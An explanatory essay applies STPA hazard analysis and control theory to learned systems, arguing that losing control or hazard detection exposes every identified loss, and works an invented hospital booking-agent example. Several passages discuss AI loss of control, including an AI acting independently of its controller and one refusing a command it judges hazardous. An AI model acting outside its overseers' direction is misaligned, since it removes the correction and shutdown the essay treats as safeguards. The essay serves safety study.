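# Controllability and hazard detection in learned systems: why a system that cannot be governed or monitored carries every identified loss

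## Losses, hazards and feedback control: the terms the argument uses

Safety engineering is the practice of designing and running technical systems so that they do not cause outcomes somebody has ruled out in advance, such as deaths, leaked secrets or poisoned land. Safety engineers usually list these outcomes first, then work back to the system states that could produce them. Most such states could produce only some of these outcomes, but there is an argument that two could produce all of them: one in which nobody can control the system, and one in which nobody can notice that its behaviour has become dangerous.

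Bald tyres make a car more likely to skid, and a broken door lock makes it more likely to be stolen. But if the brakes have failed and the windscreen has turned opaque, the driver has no defence against hitting a pedestrian, a lorry or a wall, because avoiding any of them requires seeing it and stopping. It is much less obvious whether the same holds for learned systems. A learned system includes its people and procedures, and has a component whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification.

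### Losses, hazards and constraints

Most of the vocabulary comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis procedure she developed. In the STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as any outcome that affects something stakeholders value and that they find unacceptable. A stakeholder is anyone with something at stake in the system. Because the definition depends on stakeholders' values, no engineering test can determine which outcomes count as losses. Examples include death, injury, a leak of sensitive information, a failed mission and a ruined reputation.

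A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in its surroundings. A chemical plant that vents toxic gas while the wind blows away from the town has hurt nobody, but it is in a hazardous state because its engineers do not control the wind. So when an analyst links a hazard to a loss, they are recording that the loss could happen, without estimating how likely it is.

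Leveson and Thomas follow each hazard with a list of the losses it can lead to. The same information fits in a hazard-loss table, with a row for each hazard and a column for each loss. Their example lists cover aircraft, satellites and nuclear plants, and contain eight hazards and eight losses. A satellite that cannot collect scientific data leads to one loss, the loss of the mission. A nuclear plant that releases dangerous materials leads to four, and no hazard on the list leads to more. A row with a mark in every column would be unusual, although a count taken across several industries is weak evidence for this.

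It is debatable whether loss of control is a hazard at all. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing hazards with their causes, and their first example of the mistake is "brake failure", which describes a part of the vehicle rather than the state of the whole. Strictly, then, the car above is in a hazardous state because it cannot keep a safe distance from obstacles, and the brakes and windscreen are the causes. However, their handbook lists an uncontrolled aircraft as an example of an unsafe condition. Failure to notice is harder to classify as a hazard, because the handbook lists both "brake failure not annunciated" and a distracted operator as causes. An analyst who wants non-detection as a row in the table has to word it as a state of the entire system, in which hazardous behaviour continues and nobody responsible knows of it.

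A safety constraint restates a hazard as a requirement to prevent it. If the hazard is that aircraft fly closer together than the minimum separation, the constraint is that they must keep that separation. A fallback constraint applies once the hazard has occurred. If two aircraft do come too close, someone or something must detect it and act to prevent a collision. The argument about every loss depends on this requirement for both detection and action.

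### One control loop

A controller is whatever enforces the constraints. It may be a person, a team, a computer program or, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), an agent built on a language model. The controlled process is whatever the controller's commands act on.

*An STPA Primer* (2013), an earlier tutorial, illustrates the loop with a thermostat. The controlled process is a room with a heater in it. A sensor sends the room's temperature to the thermostat as feedback. The thermostat stores the reading as its current estimate of the room, and this estimate and any assumptions about how the room responds to heat make up the process model. The thermostat follows a rule to switch the heater on when the estimate is below the temperature somebody has set. Switching the heater on is a control action. The room then warms, and the sensor sends a new reading.

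Now suppose that the sensor hangs in a patch of sun. The controller estimates twenty-two degrees when the room is at fourteen, so the heater stays off, even though the sensor, rule and heater all work as designed. Leveson holds that accidents often happen this way, when the controller's process model no longer matches the process. The controller may then give the wrong command, fail to give a needed one, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a time.

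Missing feedback can cause damage in unexpected places. Leveson and Thomas describe a case from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz, in which the pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking while identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel as a braking aircraft comes to rest, so they pressed the pedals longer and harder. Restoring the dip was a better fix than strengthening the pedals, which would have hidden the problem.

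Real systems stack these control loops. A flight crew commands the automation and the automation commands the brakes, so the automation is both a controlled process and a controller. In a diagram of these loops, an arrow for a command shows only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas stress that it does not imply obedience, so the analyst must still ask how a command could be wrong or not be carried out.

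### From reliable parts to safe systems

Older hazard analysis methods, which mostly took shape in the 1960s, treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture enters a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened tank bursts under pressure and the fragments injure someone. Engineers using these methods make each link less likely, with better steel or a barrier, and combine the probabilities of the links to estimate the probability of the accident. This simplification was reasonable for electromechanical machines, because testing removed most of their design errors and the remaining failures were largely random breakage.

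The sociologist Charles Perrow attacked the optimism behind it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that in complex, tightly coupled systems, where trouble in one part passes quickly to the next, small failures will sooner or later interact in ways nobody foresaw, and that designers cannot engineer such accidents away. Leveson also emphasizes interaction, but holds that an accident need not involve any failed component and that designers can find and constrain unsafe interactions.

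The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is a clear example of a system failing although no part had broken. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that the engineers had reused, almost unchanged, the Ariane 4 units that measure a rocket's attitude and motion. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number grew too large for the software to convert. The unit then shut down its processor, as the specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and stopped at almost the same moment. The result, in the Board's words, was the switch-off of "two still healthy critical units". Redundancy is the usual protection against unreliable parts, but it did not help here because both units did what their specification required.

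Leveson and Thomas also cite the Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) identifies the probable cause as a false touchdown signal, produced by sensors in the legs as they unfolded. The software retained the signal and would have cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. Leveson and Thomas hold that no component had failed, since the software requirements never mentioned these false signals. But the Board writes that the logic for ignoring early signals "was not properly implemented", which sounds much like a faulty component. A review team had also already listed this failure in a fault tree, one of the older methods, but did not pursue it because of the contractor's description of the software. The case therefore shows a dangerous interaction between leg, sensor and program, but not that the older methods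 could not have identified it.

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's general account of accidents, treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when a system's controllers, from the valve up to the regulator, do not enforce the safety constraints. Broken parts are one way this can happen. "Control" here includes physical design, working procedures, law, insurance and even self-interest. This broad definition helps explain why several safeguards can fail together. At the Bhopal chemical plant, the scrubber, flare tower, refrigeration and alarms were all out of action at the same time, which would be a very unlikely coincidence if they were independent barriers. *An STPA Primer* attributes it to financial pressure, which had worn down all of them over the years.

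### What learning changes

The Ariane 501 investigators could find the faulty instruction in a specification. Nobody can do that for a component that learns its behaviour from data, because its developers choose the examples, objective and training procedure but no one writes down the resulting behaviour. It is also less clear what it means for such a component to have "not failed", since that presupposes a requirement that the component meets. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) notes that traditional hazard analysis has worked best where behaviour is mostly deterministic, objectives are explicit and stable, and the system acquires no new capabilities in use. AI can violate all of these conditions. It can also cause a hazard while behaving exactly as its training shaped it to behave.

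Inputs drift as well. A model trained on last year's patients or prices can produce worse outputs on this year's, even though the model has not changed. Sometimes the system itself causes the drift. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI, describes a feedback loop of this kind in predictive policing. Biased patrols make more arrests in neighbourhoods that police already watch closely, and the arrest records then become training data for the next model.

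| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's application to AI |
|---|---|
| Reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, including the organisation that uses the model |
| Chains of events cannot adequately describe accidents | Set constraints on people and institutions as well as software |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | State goals, actions, observations and models explicitly |
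| Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Keep the mental models of designers, operators and affected people aligned |
| Reliable software can be unsafe | Include software and its suppliers in the hazard analysis |
| Systems migrate towards higher risk | Use audits, investigations and reporting systems during operation |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build a culture in which people can report problems |

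Reliability is different from safety, although AI is often judged by the model's error rate. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives two examples. Weather models make mistakes, but aviation copes because fresh measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes. Face recognition can be accurate and still do grave harm when used by someone who wants to persecute a group. If losses are defined by what stakeholders find unacceptable, this harm counts as a loss whether it is classed as misuse or as an accident.

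The lesson about probabilities leads to four conditions for control. The controller must have a goal that includes the safety constraints, be able to affect the state of the system, be able to ascertain that state, and have a model of the process. (Dobbe calls the whole set a "process model", a wider use of the term than the handbook's.) Inability to act is a failure of the second condition, and inability to notice is a failure of the third. The goal and the model can also fail by themselves, as they largely did in Dobbe's main example. Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and the data protection regulator found that officials had used a risk classification system. The officials had ample power to act. According to Dobbe, the inputs were illegitimate, the system did not represent how a false accusation affects a family, and no constraint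 prevented such accusations.

Uncertainty about capabilities makes the model condition especially hard to meet. Dobbe (2025) highlights an admission in the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, that developers still struggle to estimate reliably what general-purpose AI can do. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes the constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy, but an operator who cannot measure those capabilities cannot tell whether the constraint is met.

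### Three senses of "controllability"

In control theory, controllability has an exact meaning that goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. Let a vector x of n numbers describe the state of a system, and let x change at the rate Ax + Bu, where u stands for the commands and the matrices A and B are fixed. The system is controllable if commands can take it from any state to any other in finite time. This is true exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, which means that the commands, directly or through the system's own dynamics, can push the state in every direction. The companion property is observability. If the sensors report y = Cx, the system is observable when a record of the readings and commands over some interval determines the starting state. This is true exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ in a column has rank n.

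Suppose a car on a straight road has position and speed as its state and acceleration as its command. The car is controllable because the pedals change its speed and its speed changes its position. If its only sensor is a speedometer, it is not observable, because the same record of speeds fits any starting point on the road. A driver behind an opaque windscreen would therefore know the car's speed but not its position.

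Kalman's standard is both too strict and too lax for safety. It requires that commands can bring the system to every state, but a driver only needs to avoid the unsafe ones. It also allows any finite time and any strength of command, so a car with weak brakes counts as controllable even if it can't stop before hitting a pedestrian.

The car industry uses "controllability" in a narrower sense. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, engineers rate how likely the driver or someone else on the road would be to avert harm after a malfunction creates a dangerous situation. Class C0 covers situations that are controllable in general, C1 those that at least 99 per cent of people could handle, C2 those that at least 90 per cent could, and C3 the rest. Engineers combine this rating with the severity of the harm and the frequency of the driving situation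 to decide how rigorous the development must be. The rating is based on the assumption that someone present can notice the danger and has some means of reacting.

In this argument, controllability is the ability to keep a system out of hazardous states, or to bring it back from them in time. Official definitions of loss of control are similar. Barrett and colleagues quote one from the code of practice under the EU's AI Act: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They also note that Gomez disagrees and considers losing control of an AI a harm in itself, which would move it from the rows of the hazard-loss table to the columns. Following STAMP, they themselves say that control has been lost whenever a controlled system violates its safety constraints. If that were the definition, every accident would count as a loss of control, and the claim that loss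 of control can lead to every loss would be true but trivial. The claim is informative only if a system can have or lack controllability before anything goes wrong.

Hazard detection relates to Kalman's observability in a similar way. Detecting a hazard means noticing that a system is entering a hazardous state, which is possible without reconstructing the system's full state. A smoke alarm does this with a single reading. But detection must also come in time, so a perfect reconstruction that arrives after the fire counts only as observation.

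## The theoretical argument: why losing control or detection exposes every loss

The four conditions for control that Dobbe applied to the Dutch benefits scandal come from *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson's full account of STAMP. They are a goal, the power to act, a model of the system and the ability to observe it, and Leveson took them from earlier systems theory. In engineered systems, actuators such as valves or brakes usually provide the power to act, and sensors provide the observations.

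Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014), in *Safety management*, give almost the same list of conditions for nuclear plants, but they replace the goal with a preference relation, which separates wanted outcomes from unwanted ones. They say all the conditions are necessary for successful control. If they are right, a controller that lacks any one of them can keep a system safe only by luck.

Taken literally, this makes four fatal gaps rather than two. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a truck driver who has a heart attack at the wheel and can no longer set any goals. That truck is as dangerous as one with a blind driver. The best reason for singling out action and observation is that goals and models usually go wrong about one thing at a time. In 1987 the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring believing the car deck doors were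 shut, and the ship capsized. He was wrong about the doors, not the engines or the rudder. But sensors and actuators can also fail one at a time, so the argument applies in full only when sight or power is lost completely.

The model condition also has the weakest proof behind it. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" (quoted by Chin and colleagues). But their theorem covers regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible, so it does not rule out a crude controller that does tolerably well without a model.

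### Blindness and powerlessness

Ashby was a founder of cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety (1956) holds that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Chin and colleagues illustrate it with a heating system. A heater that copes with mild weather but not with a blizzard lacks the necessary variety, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat takes one reading a year.

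The law follows from counting outcomes. Suppose six different disturbances can strike a system, and under any one fixed response each leads to a different outcome. A controller with only one response leaves all six outcomes possible. With two responses, at most two disturbances can end in the same outcome, so at least three outcomes remain possible. The controller needs six responses to bring every disturbance to the desired outcome.

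A controller that has all six responses but cannot see the disturbances must respond the same way every time or pick a response at random, so all six outcomes are possible again. It is no better off than a powerless controller. The count does not depend on what the outcomes are, so the argument can cover losses as different as fires, leaked records and crashed aircraft.

The count assumes that a fixed response leaves the outcomes different. A thick concrete wall around a reactor breaks that assumption, since many different leaks all end as a contained leak without anyone having to respond. *Engineering a Safer World* calls such protections passive controls, because they maintain safety by being there. Active controls must detect the hazardous event, measure some variable, diagnose what the measurement means, and respond, all before a loss occurs.

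An active control cannot work if nobody can detect the hazard or nobody can respond to it. If the same failure of detection or response affects all the active controls at once, every safety constraint that depends on them goes unenforced, and every loss those constraints prevented becomes possible. The conditions and the four stages are Leveson's, and the conclusion about every loss is an inference from them. Barrett and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they discuss an AI that acts independently of its controller. They judge the potential for loss of control to be lower where people can see and correct such behaviour, and higher where they cannot see it or cannot correct it. Their judgement concerns how control is lost and leaves open which losses follow.

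### The fraction of each loss that remains

A simple formula illustrates how detection and control combine, though nobody has measured its terms for a real system. Let d be the probability that somebody detects a hazard in time, and c the probability that they correct it once detected. Feedback then averts the loss with probability dc, and the fraction of each loss that remains is 1 − dc. If d and c are both 0.9, 19 per cent of each loss remains. If either is zero, all of every loss remains, whatever the value of the other.

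The formula multiplies the two abilities, so improving one helps little when the other is poor. If operators can correct only one detected hazard in ten, doubling d from 0.5 to 1 reduces the remaining fraction from 95 per cent to 90 per cent. The formula also ignores false alarms, which can make people stop trusting a detector.

The argument applies one value of d to every loss, which requires the protections to share something. A hospital's smoke detectors and its checks for leaked patient records share nothing, so a fault in one does not affect the other. Suppose instead a plant has three safeguards, each of which corrects a hazard nine times in ten once an alarm has sounded. If each safeguard has its own alarm, which also works nine times in ten and independently of the others, all three safeguards fail together in 0.19³ of cases, or 0.7 per cent. If all three depend on the same alarm,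 they fail together in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³ of cases, or about 10 per cent. Adding a fourth safeguard to that alarm would hardly help, because none of them acts in the tenth of cases in which the alarm fails.

Engineers call this common cause failure. Wahlström and Rollenhagen consider it the most serious remaining threat to a plant with several layers of protection. They hold that designers can make it less likely by separating and diversifying the layers but can never rule it out. The cause can be organisational, as at Bhopal, where financial pressure had disabled one safety device after another.

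Detection also has a common cause, the designer's foresight. When operators stood next to their machines, they could feel vibration and heat, and a flickering needle in the cab of a train showed that the valves were opening and that the gauge was connected. *Engineering a Safer World* describes how remote and electronic controls removed this direct feedback, so designers now have to decide in advance what operators will need to know. If they never imagined a situation, they probably provided neither a safeguard against it nor a display that would reveal it. Hazards with a low c therefore tend to have a low d.

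### Kalman's tests in a system of two numbers

Kalman's rank tests support the same conclusion for systems whose state is a list of numbers, but they also reveal an exception. Suppose the system now changes in steps, with the state x becoming Ax + Bu at the next step. For a state of two numbers, the controllability test requires [B, AB] to have rank 2, and the observability test requires C stacked on CA to have rank 2.

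A two-state example has A = diag(1.1, 0.9), B = (0, 1) as a column, and C = (0, 1). At each step, x₁ becomes 1.1x₁ and x₂ becomes 0.9x₂ + u, and the sensor measures only x₂. Both states are deviations from a safe value of zero. The columns of [B, AB] are (0, 1) and (0, 0.9), which point in the same direction, so the rank is 1. The rows of the observability matrix are also (0, 1) and (0, 0.9), so its rank is 1 as well. Both tests require rank 2, so the system is neither controllable nor observable.

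An operator can bring x₂ to zero with the single command u = −0.9x₂, and from then on the display reads zero. Meanwhile, x₁ grows by 10% at every step, reaching 2.6 times its starting value after ten steps and more than ten times after 25. The operator can neither influence x₁ nor see it, and so has no sign that anything is wrong.

Now suppose an engineer connects the commands to both numbers, so that B = (1, 1), but leaves the display unchanged. The rank of [B, AB] rises to 2 and the system becomes controllable, but the operator still can't reliably keep x₁ near zero. Imagine two copies of the system, identical except that x₁ starts at +1 in one and at −1 in the other. The display shows the same readings for both, so any rule that turns readings into commands gives both copies the same commands. The gap between the two values of x₁ therefore grows by a tenth at every step, whatever the commands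 are. It grows from 2 to 5.2 in ten steps, so x₁ must then be at least 2.6 away from zero in one of the copies. Unlimited force would not change this, because the operator doesn't know which way to push. *Clarifying Cognitive Control and the Controllable Connectome* (2018), which applies control theory to the brain, makes the general point that observability sets a basic limit on how well anyone can design a control system.

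If the engineer improves the display instead, with C = (1, 1) and B back at (0, 1), the system becomes observable but not controllable. The operator can work out x₁ from two successive readings and watch it grow. The only useful response left is to move people out of the way, which does not reduce the hazard but may prevent the loss.

The exception appears when 1.1 changes to 0.8 in the original system. Both ranks are still 1, so by Kalman's tests the system is as uncontrollable and unobservable as before. But x₁ now shrinks by a fifth at every step, leaving 11 per cent after ten steps, so nobody needs to control it. Control theorists have weaker terms that allow for this. A system is stabilisable if every part that the commands cannot reach dies out by itself, and detectable if every part that the sensors miss does so.

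These are closer to what safety requires, but they still don't account for time. If x₁ starts at 10 and the safe limit is 5, it passes through 8, 6.4 and 5.1 before it drops below the limit, and people may get hurt during those steps.

The tests require someone to write down A, B and C. Nobody can do this for a learned system together with its users and the organisation around it. However, *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines controllability for language models, with prompts as the commands, and *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attempts.

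### What a blind controller can still do

Losing detection is not quite as bad as losing control, because some controls work without it. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and someone outside the room wants it off. If the only control is a button that toggles the lamp, pressing it without looking leaves the lamp just as likely to be on. With a separate "off" button, they could turn the lamp off without looking.

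Touchette and Lloyd (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general limit of this kind. They measure control by how far it reduces a system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about the state the system is in. Every bit of information that a controller gathers allows it to reduce the entropy by at most one bit more than it could have done without looking. In the notation of *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), the limit for a single action is

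ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

where ΔH(closed) is the reduction with feedback, ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible without it, and I(X; C) is the information that the controller C has about the state X. For the lamp with the switching button, ΔH(open) is zero, one look provides one bit, and that bit is enough to remove the whole uncertainty. A controller that can observe nothing has I(X; C) = 0, but it keeps ΔH(open).

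In safety terms, ΔH(open) covers routine actions that don't depend on anyone noticing a hazard. An oven timer prevents some fires that nobody would have detected, and a nightly restart clears some faults that no monitor would have found. If such a routine removes a hazard with probability s, independently of any detection, the remaining fraction of the loss becomes (1 − s)(1 − dc). With no detection and s = 0.3, 70 per cent of the loss remains. The claim that losing detection exposes every loss in full therefore assumes that no such routine removes any hazards.

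Such routines have limits. According to Wahlström and Rollenhagen, the nuclear industry relied on prepared emergency responses before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 because it expected them to be faster and more accurate than responses that operators improvised. But someone has to prepare a response for every situation that may arise, which again requires foresight. Entropy is also an imperfect stand-in for safety, since there is no uncertainty about the state of a reactor that is certain to be melting.

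### How far "every" reaches

Like any mark in a hazard-loss table, the claim is about which losses are possible, not how likely or large they are, so an uncontrolled paper mill and an uncontrolled nuclear plant might both have every loss marked. "Every" also covers only the losses that the system has the means to cause, which for a chess program would not include poisoning a river.

Losing control or detection does not expose losses that designers have made physically impossible. Leveson describes a high-power electrical outlet behind a door, with the circuit running through the door. Opening the door breaks the circuit, so nobody can touch a live outlet, even when nobody is watching. Old railway signals had weights that pulled the arm to "stop" if the cable snapped. Some aircraft have wheels that fall and lock into the landing position if the pressure that holds them up fails. *Beyond Normal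 Accidents*, a paper on the STAMP group's site at MIT, rates eliminating hazards, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, among the most effective approaches to safety. In a learned system, the equivalent is to withhold the means of doing harm. A model that has no access to patient records cannot leak them, even if it is otherwise out of control.

Whether this counts against the claim depends on how broadly "control" is defined. *An STPA Primer* includes interlocks and fail-safe design among the ways to control a system. If losing control means losing those too, the exception disappears, but the claim becomes true by definition because the system has no protection left. The claim is more useful if "control" means feedback control, because it then implies that designers can reduce the number of exposed losses before the system runs.

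It also implies that when an engineer replaces a physical interlock with software, one more loss comes to depend on detection and response. An active version of the electrical outlet would need a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to cut the power, and either could fail. *Engineering a Safer World* acknowledges that there are often good reasons for active controls, such as flexibility, lower weight and operation over long distances. Passive protections also wear out, so even a concrete wall eventually depends on someone to inspect and repair it.

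A further limit is that safety requires only a small part of full control. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who controls a flock with a dog's help, without controlling each sheep. They also describe a tourist who loses control of the route when the road to the airport is blocked, but can still save the holiday by taking another road or a later flight. They cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that institutions sometimes have to give up control of details to achieve their larger aims, as when managers leave researchers to solve a problem in their own way. Similarly, a chatbot's operator does not dictate each sentence it produces, but needs to be able to keep it away from hazardous outputs or take it offline.

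The operator must also be able to do this in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. If the driver takes one second to react and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs 49 metres to stop. A driver who sees an obstacle 60 metres ahead stops safely. In fog that hides everything beyond 40 metres, the same driver with the same brakes hits the obstacle at about 39 kilometres per hour. Control fails here even though the driver can see and the brakes work. Braking still almost halves the impact speed, so late control reduces the size of the loss. A formula that counts each hazard as either averted or not cannot represent this reduction.

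*Engineering a Safer World* lists three sources of delay: actuators may respond late, the process may change slowly, and sensors may take readings only at intervals. Barrett and colleagues add the difference in speed between people and AI. If an AI acts faster than its human controllers can respond, they have to act on predictions of its behaviour, which may be poor when the system is complex. One remedy is to give people more time to respond. Nuclear designers follow a "grace rule", under which a plant must be able to remain safe without manual intervention for a set time, often thirty minutes.

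The risk also depends on how long the gap lasts. If the operators of a plant lose control for an hour, they risk only the losses whose hazards arise in that hour. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, which Barrett and colleagues quote, describes systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If control never returns, every hazard on the list has time to arise, so exposure to every loss is much more than a worst-case possibility.

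Detection also requires people to know what to look for. Wahlström and Rollenhagen divide a system's possible states into those that are safe, those that are unsafe and those whose safety is undecided. An operator may clearly observe a state of the third kind without knowing that anything needs correcting. Learned systems probably have many such states, since no specification marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

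### Why control is not enough

Where safety depends on feedback, control and detection are necessary but not sufficient. Wahlström and Rollenhagen think that engineers can state necessary conditions for the safety of a whole plant but not sufficient ones, because someone can always argue that an unknown sequence of events would cause an accident. They think sufficient conditions may be possible only for restricted parts of a plant. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a less hopeful view, that a model of the system and a sufficient range of responses do not ensure effective regulation, "let alone ethical regulation".

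The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how hard it can be to say which condition failed. According to Chin and colleagues, engineers correctly identified the danger that the rubber O-rings would fail in cold weather, but managers under schedule pressure launched anyway. On this account, detection worked and the decision was bad. *Engineering a Safer World* instead stresses that the people who decided to launch did not know that the second O-ring provided no real backup, because this information had never reached the relevant NASA database. This would mean that feedback within the organisation was broken. Both accounts can be true. If the engineers know of a hazard but the person who can stop the launch does not, the hazard has not been detected in the sense that matters for d.

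Controllers may also know of a hazard and choose to leave it alone. Barrett and colleagues describe operators who see that they should take an AI system offline but don't, because their revenue or a critical service depends on it. In the formula, c is then close to zero even though the off switch works. Wahlström and Rollenhagen give a similar example, in which a group that investigates incidents at a plant loses its whole purpose if managers merely file its reports.

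Obedience is not always safe either. Barrett and colleagues include a case in which an AI understands the system's aims better than its controller does and refuses a command that would create a hazard. Greater controllability would make that situation worse. A system that reliably follows commands will also follow those of someone who wants to do harm, and under Kalman's definition, the states that commands can reach include the unsafe ones. So every loss may be possible in a fully controllable system too, if the wrong person controls it. Control makes it possible to prevent the losses, but whether the controller does so depends on their goals.

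### Loss of control as a hazard or as a loss

In the argument so far, loss of control is a hazard, which Barrett and colleagues describe as the more common view. Gomez instead counts it as a loss, a psychological harm that people should prevent regardless of its other consequences.

Whether loss of control is classed as a hazard or a loss changes what the claim asserts. If it is a hazard, the claim fills a row of the hazard-loss table, and each mark in that row could be wrong. An analyst might find that a physical interlock prevents one of the losses regardless of who is in control. If it is a loss, the table gains a column, and a system that nobody can control causes at least one loss by definition. That does not establish that the system can also kill someone or leak a secret, which still requires the argument from feedback. An analyst may reasonably enter loss of control as both a row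 and a column, as long as nobody counts the cell where the two meet as evidence.

The two views disagree about the system with the factor of 0.8. Nobody can influence or observe x₁, but it decays toward zero by itself. If it never exceeds a safe limit, there is no hazard, and on the common view nothing needs fixing. On Gomez's view, the people who have lost control of it may still have been harmed. This disagreement is about values, so no measurement of the system could resolve it.

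Treating every lack of control as a loss may be a mistake. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity does not control the sunrise, and few people regard that as a harm. They also discuss the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that control is not always good. Self-control usually is, but control over other people can be slavery, and some forms of control over AI might also be wrong. Vacek replies that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. Nyholm's argument is an objection to a column that would record any reduction in human control as damage. It is a weaker objection to the row, because a state can be hazardous even if the only ways to avoid it are objectionable.

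Safety engineering treats a hazard as urgent, though people who favour Gomez's view may worry that the word suggests something that can wait. *Hazardous states and accidents*, a forum essay that draws on Leveson, argues that being unable to maintain the constraints is already a safety problem, whether or not an accident follows. Aviation authorities, for example, investigate a flight that lands with less than thirty minutes of fuel even if everyone on board is unharmed. By that standard, operators who find that they cannot control a system have to act at once, even if no loss has occurred.

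Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so what people can lose is control over the things they care about. This can happen without any AI escaping or gaining control of anything. If people swamp the courts with fake evidence made by AI, for example, judges may lose the ability to establish facts even though each AI did what its user asked. People might also lose control of a particular system and still secure everything they want by other means. Under this definition, losing control over whether a loss occurs already means being exposed to that loss. The claim that losing control exposes people to every loss therefore needs the narrower sense of control, which is control of the system.

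## How designers identify hazardous states and unsafe control actions

To show that a system without control or detection could lead to any of the identified losses, analysts need to know which hazards lead to those losses and how each hazard could arise. Leveson and Thomas describe a four-step method for this, called STPA. Analysts list the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and explain how each of those actions could occur. They can start before the system is built, and they return to earlier steps when they learn something new in later ones.

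The following example, including all its numbers and events, is invented. A hospital lets a software agent change its appointment database. The agent reads messages from patients and clinics. It books, moves and deletes appointments, and updates patients' addresses. Its behaviour comes from training. A small team of booking staff supervises the agent and can suspend it.

### Step one: losses and hazards

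The analyst first decides what belongs to the system. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that designers have some control over. In the hospital these are the agent, the database, the booking staff and their procedures, while patients, their messages and the postal service are outside. Berger's *STPA Guide* (2024), a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, also recommends listing the conditions in which the system will operate. For the hospital these would include nights and weekends, when fewer staff are watching.

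The analyst then asks what each stakeholder values and turns the answers into losses. Patients want treatment and privacy, clinics want a booking service that works, and managers want to stay within budget. The four losses are therefore missed care, disclosure of records, loss of service, and overspending. "Agent error" would not belong on the list, because a loss should not name a component or a cause.

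By definition, a hazard is a state of the system, not of a component or the surroundings, that leads to a loss in some worst case. It must also be a state that designers never want the system to enter.

"Aircraft in flight" fails the last test because an aircraft has to fly to be useful, and "the agent can change appointments" fails for the same reason. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since it doesn't specify what is wrong, and suggest merging hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

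The invented hospital has five hazards, each with a short name for later use:

| Hazard | Missed care | Disclosure of records | Loss of service | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wrong bookings:* the database lacks an appointment that a patient needs | Yes | | | Yes |
| *Exposed records:* appointment details go to people with no right to see them | | Yes | | Yes |
| *Booking outage:* clinics cannot make or read bookings during opening hours | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
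| *Lost control:* staff cannot stop or reverse the agent's changes within an hour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Lost feedback:* staff cannot see hazardous changes within an hour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows have a mark in every column because the agent's changes can create any of the first three hazards. If the agent deletes a needed appointment, a patient may miss treatment. If it enters an old address, a letter about a clinic visit may reach a former partner. If it starts a huge update, the update may lock the database.

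Loss of control passes the worst-case test, but less obviously. The worst case covers only conditions outside the system, and the agent is inside it. If the agent never made a harmful change, staff could lose the ability to stop it and no harm would follow. However, the agent acts on messages from outside, and nobody can guarantee how it will respond to an unusual one, so the worst case includes a message that triggers a harmful change. If engineers could prove that the agent never alters an address, they might have to remove the marks for disclosure.

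The analyst derives safety constraints by restating each hazard as a requirement that would prevent it. For example, the hazard of lost control becomes the constraint "staff must be able to stop or reverse the agent's changes within an hour". An hour is probably soon enough to restore an appointment for next week, but if a letter goes to the wrong address within that hour, nobody can reverse the disclosure.

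Leveson and Thomas handle such differences by splitting a hazard into sub-hazards. For an aircraft that comes too close to objects on the ground, they ask what the crew must control and derive separate sub-hazards for deceleration, acceleration and steering. The hospital could separate deletions from changes of address, and hold letters to a new address until someone confirms the address.

### Step two: the control structure

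The control structure is a diagram of the system's control loops, with the controllers that have the most authority at the top. Downward arrows represent commands, and upward arrows represent feedback. In the hospital, managers direct the booking staff, who supervise the agent, which changes the database. Staff can also edit the database directly, so one arrow bypasses the agent. The diagram shows functions rather than physical connections, so "suspend the agent" is a single arrow even if the signal passes through several servers.

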